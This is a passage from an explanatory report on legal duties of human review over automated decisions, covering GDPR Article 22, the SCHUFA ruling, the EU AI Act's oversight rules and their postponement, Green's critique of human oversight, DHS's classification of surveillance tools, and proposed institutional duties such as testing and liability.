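Checking only the uncertain claims is best for claimants and takes a fifth as long as checking everything. It also suits the effort account well, since each check is five to ten times as likely to find an error as a check on one of the other 800 claims. Checking everything leaves claimants worse off than checking nothing, because those 800 claims contain few errors to find and many correct outputs that could be wrongly overturned.

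All of this depends on the tool giving low confidence scores to the cases it is likely to get wrong. Holstein and colleagues warn that the quality of these scores varies between models and fields, and that organisations need to test them before relying on them. A tool can also give a wrong answer a high score because its data lack something important, as Robodebt's lacked people's fortnightly earnings. If an office sent only low-scoring claims to its staff, nobody would check such a case unless the office also had them check a random sample of the high-scoring claims. In the example above, a sample of 100 would contain about two of the 15 high-scoring errors.

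## Legal duties of human review, and the evidence on whether they work

In the European Union, Britain and some American states, the law requires a person to take part in certain decisions, whatever the tool's confidence level, so an office cannot always choose which claims its staff check. Some of these laws specify what the person must read, while others specify so little that an office might try to comply just by having someone sign off on the tool's decision.

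### When a score counts as the decision

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

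European data-protection authorities said in guidance first adopted in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this guidance, an office cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a caseworker click on every flag and then claiming that a person decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the loophole further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy to withhold the factors and their weights. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

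The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the score to the loan applicant, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, this factual finding made the score a decision. A score that banks often disregarded might not count as one.

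The evidence for such a finding should be how often the caseworker follows the tool's flags, not how often she agrees with the tool overall. Suppose the tool flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and she clears 60 of those and approves the 900 unflagged claims. She agrees with the tool 94% of the time, but only 40% of the flags stop a payment. The 40% is the equivalent of what the court considered in the SCHUFA case, which was what happened to people with a bad score.

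Even if 98% of flags led to a stopped payment, that would not prove that the caseworker was rubber-stamping them. Treating the flag as the decision would still be reasonable, because it gives the claimant more protection without accusing the caseworker of anything.

It is less clear how far the ruling applies to an agency that runs its own tool. The court emphasised that three parties were involved, whereas a single agency cannot claim that another party holds the explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly and think the test is whether the automated output was decisive, even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise.

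The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can now make most such decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Human review may therefore come only after a claimant's payment has stopped.

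The GDPR may change as well. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation according to a 2026 briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules on oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in public services, policing, asylum and the courts. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

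*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official online text, requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

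Article 26, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the "necessary support". It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and does not mention automation bias or limit caseloads.

This division poorly matches the causes of over-reliance. A provider can improve the screen that the caseworker sees, but only her office can stop giving her 96 claims a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers also have to act on the causes they control. Their reading is plausible, because a caseworker who has time to check at most half her claims plainly lacks support, but no court has yet settled the point. In practice, according to the IAPP, an association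 of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight.

The Act has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two reviewers might not have prevented Angela Lipps's arrest. Police searched with a photo from a fake identity card, so two people who only compared faces could both have confirmed the match without asking whether the woman on the card had committed the fraud.

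None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk AI system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits or asylum | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system covered by product-safety law, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
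| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant design change |

A system counts as older if it is already on the market or in use when the duties for its category begin. If the caseworker's office installed its fraud tool in 2026, it could keep using the tool until August 2030 without meeting these duties. A bank could use an unchanged credit-scoring system indefinitely without meeting them.

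The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. EU lawmakers justified the change by pointing to the burden on businesses, particularly smaller ones. The weaker duty makes it harder to hold an employer to account if a reviewer still does not understand the tool after a short course.

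### Proving what a reviewer was aware of

Awareness is a state of mind, so it is hard to prove that a provider has failed to enable it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument a provider could make that it only had to supply a warning, whether or not anyone took it in, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think evidence of automation bias among reviewers could therefore help show that a provider or deployer had broken its duty.

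It would be difficult to find evidence that the tool biased a reviewer. One wrong decision rarely proves it, because the reviewer could have made the same mistake without the tool. Re-running the process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think experts would more likely examine the working conditions, including how long each decision took.

There may also be no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment tool whose provider considers its choices fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool picks four men and three women, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A manager who approves the list may have deferred to the tool or reasonably decided that a difference of one candidate is too small to show unfairness.

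Awareness would probably not prevent much over-reliance, even if courts could enforce it. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong directives. American police acted on false face matches despite policies that a match was not enough for an arrest. The traffic light for ChatGPT's diagnoses had better results, but it showed physicians which answers to doubt, which is much more useful than a general warning that people trust computers too much.

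Laux and Ruschemeier warn that pressure to prevent over-reliance could also lead providers to design systems that make reviewers doubt and override correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. They suggest that technical standards should instead refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice.

A law is easier to enforce if it specifies what the reviewer must do. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an algorithm or other software deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds cannot have done this, so a log of when each case was opened and signed could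 prove a violation without evidence of what the doctor was thinking.

Such a rule cannot guarantee good judgement, since a doctor could open every document and then follow the software anyway. But the insurer would at least have to pay for the time the doctor spends opening them. State law also has little power over private Medicare plans, such as those in the nH Predict lawsuit, because federal rules take priority.

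In September 2026 California also passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. How much it protects workers will depend on what a manager must do for a court to accept that a person took part in the decision.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Laws like these rely on people to catch a tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people cannot do the oversight expected of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because officials can point to a human reviewer as the safeguard.

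The division of labour is also odd, because people now have to oversee algorithms that governments adopted to make up for human deficiencies, as Green and Kak (2021) point out in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*. An office that buys a fraud tool because caseworkers miss fraud can't simply assume that the same caseworkers will notice when the tool is wrong.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Green's first claim. In the NHS experiment, readers using the tool missed many cancers they had caught without it, and most bail judges in one American study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But call workers in Allegheny County, who had the underlying records, experience of the job and some authority to reject a score, often made the right choice despite faulty scores. People can therefore review automated decisions effectively under some conditions,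 but few laws require those conditions.

This suggests the best reply to Green, which is that review can work if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority. Green noted in the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025). An office could give them more time for each case, but it may not want to. If the tool saves money only because nobody spends ten minutes on each file, proper review would remove much of the reason for buying it.

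More time would not always be enough for reviewers to catch errors. A Polish clerk could not have found the wrong profiles by studying them for longer, because nobody knew how people would have fared with different help. The same is true of many predictions about reoffending. In such cases an office needs to test the tool itself, and having a reviewer approve each decision adds little.

Green's second claim, that the promise of human review helps tools win approval, is about politics, so experiments on individual reviewers cannot test it. The Home Office responded to criticism of its asylum tools by emphasising that trained caseworkers make the decisions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. This evidence makes Green's claim plausible,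 but to confirm it, researchers would need to find tools that officials would have rejected without the promise of review.

### Homeland Security's use of human review

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, is a good test of Green's second claim. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. These include assessing a tool's effects on civil rights, training staff and letting affected people appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. A tool is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety.

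Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that DHS uses human review to avoid these safeguards. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity. She writes that the policy presumes several of the department's tools are high-impact, but that DHS declared they were not, on the grounds that it does not fully rely on their outputs.

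One such tool is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. In its public inventory of AI tools, DHS says the tower "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". The department has a reasonable case for not classing the tower as high-impact. Agents may learn from an alert that a person is there, but not that the person has broken a law, and they still decide what to do. If every tool that directed an official's attention were high-impact, the category could include much of the software that agencies use.

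Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. This argument is strong for the towers, because an alert may be the only reason agents visit one place instead of another. She adds that even an encounter with armed agents can have a significant effect on a migrant.

Her more general argument, that nobody can review an AI system's output without being influenced by it, is weaker. She may be right, but influence alone does not make an output a principal basis for the decision. The Allegheny call workers, for example, saw the tool's scores and still often rejected them.

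But the policy's wording seems to favour Froude. An output can be *a* principal basis for a decision even if agents also consider other things. If DHS excluded tools because it did not "fully" rely on them, it applied a much narrower test than the policy's. Dispatch records could help settle the dispute by showing how often agents went out because of an alert alone, and how often they looked at the image and decided not to go.

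If DHS exempts a tool from the high-impact requirements because a person reviews its output, it assumes that the review works. It also avoids having to assess the tool's effects and train the people who use it, which could show whether that assumption is true. It would be better to classify a tool by how the decision can affect someone, and then treat human review as a safeguard that the agency has to test.

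The EU's AI Act mostly classifies systems by their use but has a similar weak point. A provider can decide for itself that some systems for listed uses are not high-risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system may influence the person anyway. But the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, which would include many risk scores.

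### The moral crumple zone

Making a reviewer responsible for a tool's errors that she cannot realistically catch mainly changes who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the institution at that person's expense. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

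If the caseworker has 96 claims a day and the office can discipline her for every false flag she accepts, she is formally in charge but cannot do the checks that would justify blaming her. The AI Act's awareness duty could make this worse, because a provider that has warned her about automation bias can say she knew the danger.

A professional who accepts a wrong output deserves some of the blame if they had the time, information and authority to catch the error but skipped an easy check. If their institution failed to provide those things, it should take the blame. Police could have made a few phone calls before arresting Lipps, but in a case like this the department may share the blame for giving its detectives no written rules or training.

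Courts can also hold an institution responsible for its software's output. The judge in the humanities-grants case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own.

### Duties on the institution

Green proposes that institutional oversight replace human oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that its plan for human review works, and give the public a say.

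| Duty | Where it might have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool and its reviewers before use | Robodebt, whose averaging failed for people with uneven earnings | Staff may check more carefully during a test |
| Give notice and reasons | Britain's asylum claimants, who do not see the AI summaries | Some people cannot use the information |
| Offer an appeal before the loss | Michigan, which took wages and tax refunds first | Real fraud may continue for longer |
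| Publish error and override rates | Spain's VioGén, whose known override rate is 12 years old | An office may measure errors badly |
| Compensate people for harm | Families pursued over false debts | Many people never make a claim |

A test before use should measure the decisions the whole process produces, as well as the tool's accuracy. An office that tested only the tool would not learn whether checking every claim made decisions worse, as it did in the earlier example.

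Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too costly to require everywhere. But a basic test could be inexpensive. Reviewing 100 fictional claims, each with an error planted in the tool's output, would take staff about 17 hours at ten minutes per claim. The results would measure the share of errors they accept to within about 10 percentage points. The test would also need to include correct outputs to measure how often staff overturn those.

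Notice and reasons help people challenge a decision. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The Omnibus kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) and did not expressly postpone this right. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

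Dutch officials did not know why the childcare-benefits model had scored an application highly, so they could not have explained the score to the parents. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled, in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

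An appeal is most useful if the claimant's payments continue until someone independent has heard the case, but it corrects only the mistakes that people contest. Published figures from a random sample of all decisions could show how common the others are. The office should report how often staff override the tool, how many wrong outputs they accept and how many correct ones they reject, broken down by claimant group. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not require continued payments, independent appeals or the publication of these figures.

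Liability gives an institution a financial reason to prevent errors, but a weak one if few victims seek compensation. Suppose a wrong decision costs a claimant £1,000, and checking 1,000 claims would prevent 40 wrong decisions without creating new ones. The checks would take 167 hours, cost about £3,300 at £20 an hour, and save claimants £40,000. If only one victim in 20 is compensated, the checks would save the institution just £2,000, so it would lose money by doing them. If it had to find and compensate everyone it wronged, the checks would save it £40,000.

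Liability works better when it falls on the institution rather than the caseworker, because the institution can hire more staff, buy a different tool or ask for page references in a summary, while the caseworker can only work faster or refuse to sign. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Claimants in Europe still have other routes, including the GDPR, but they generally have to know first that a tool was involved.
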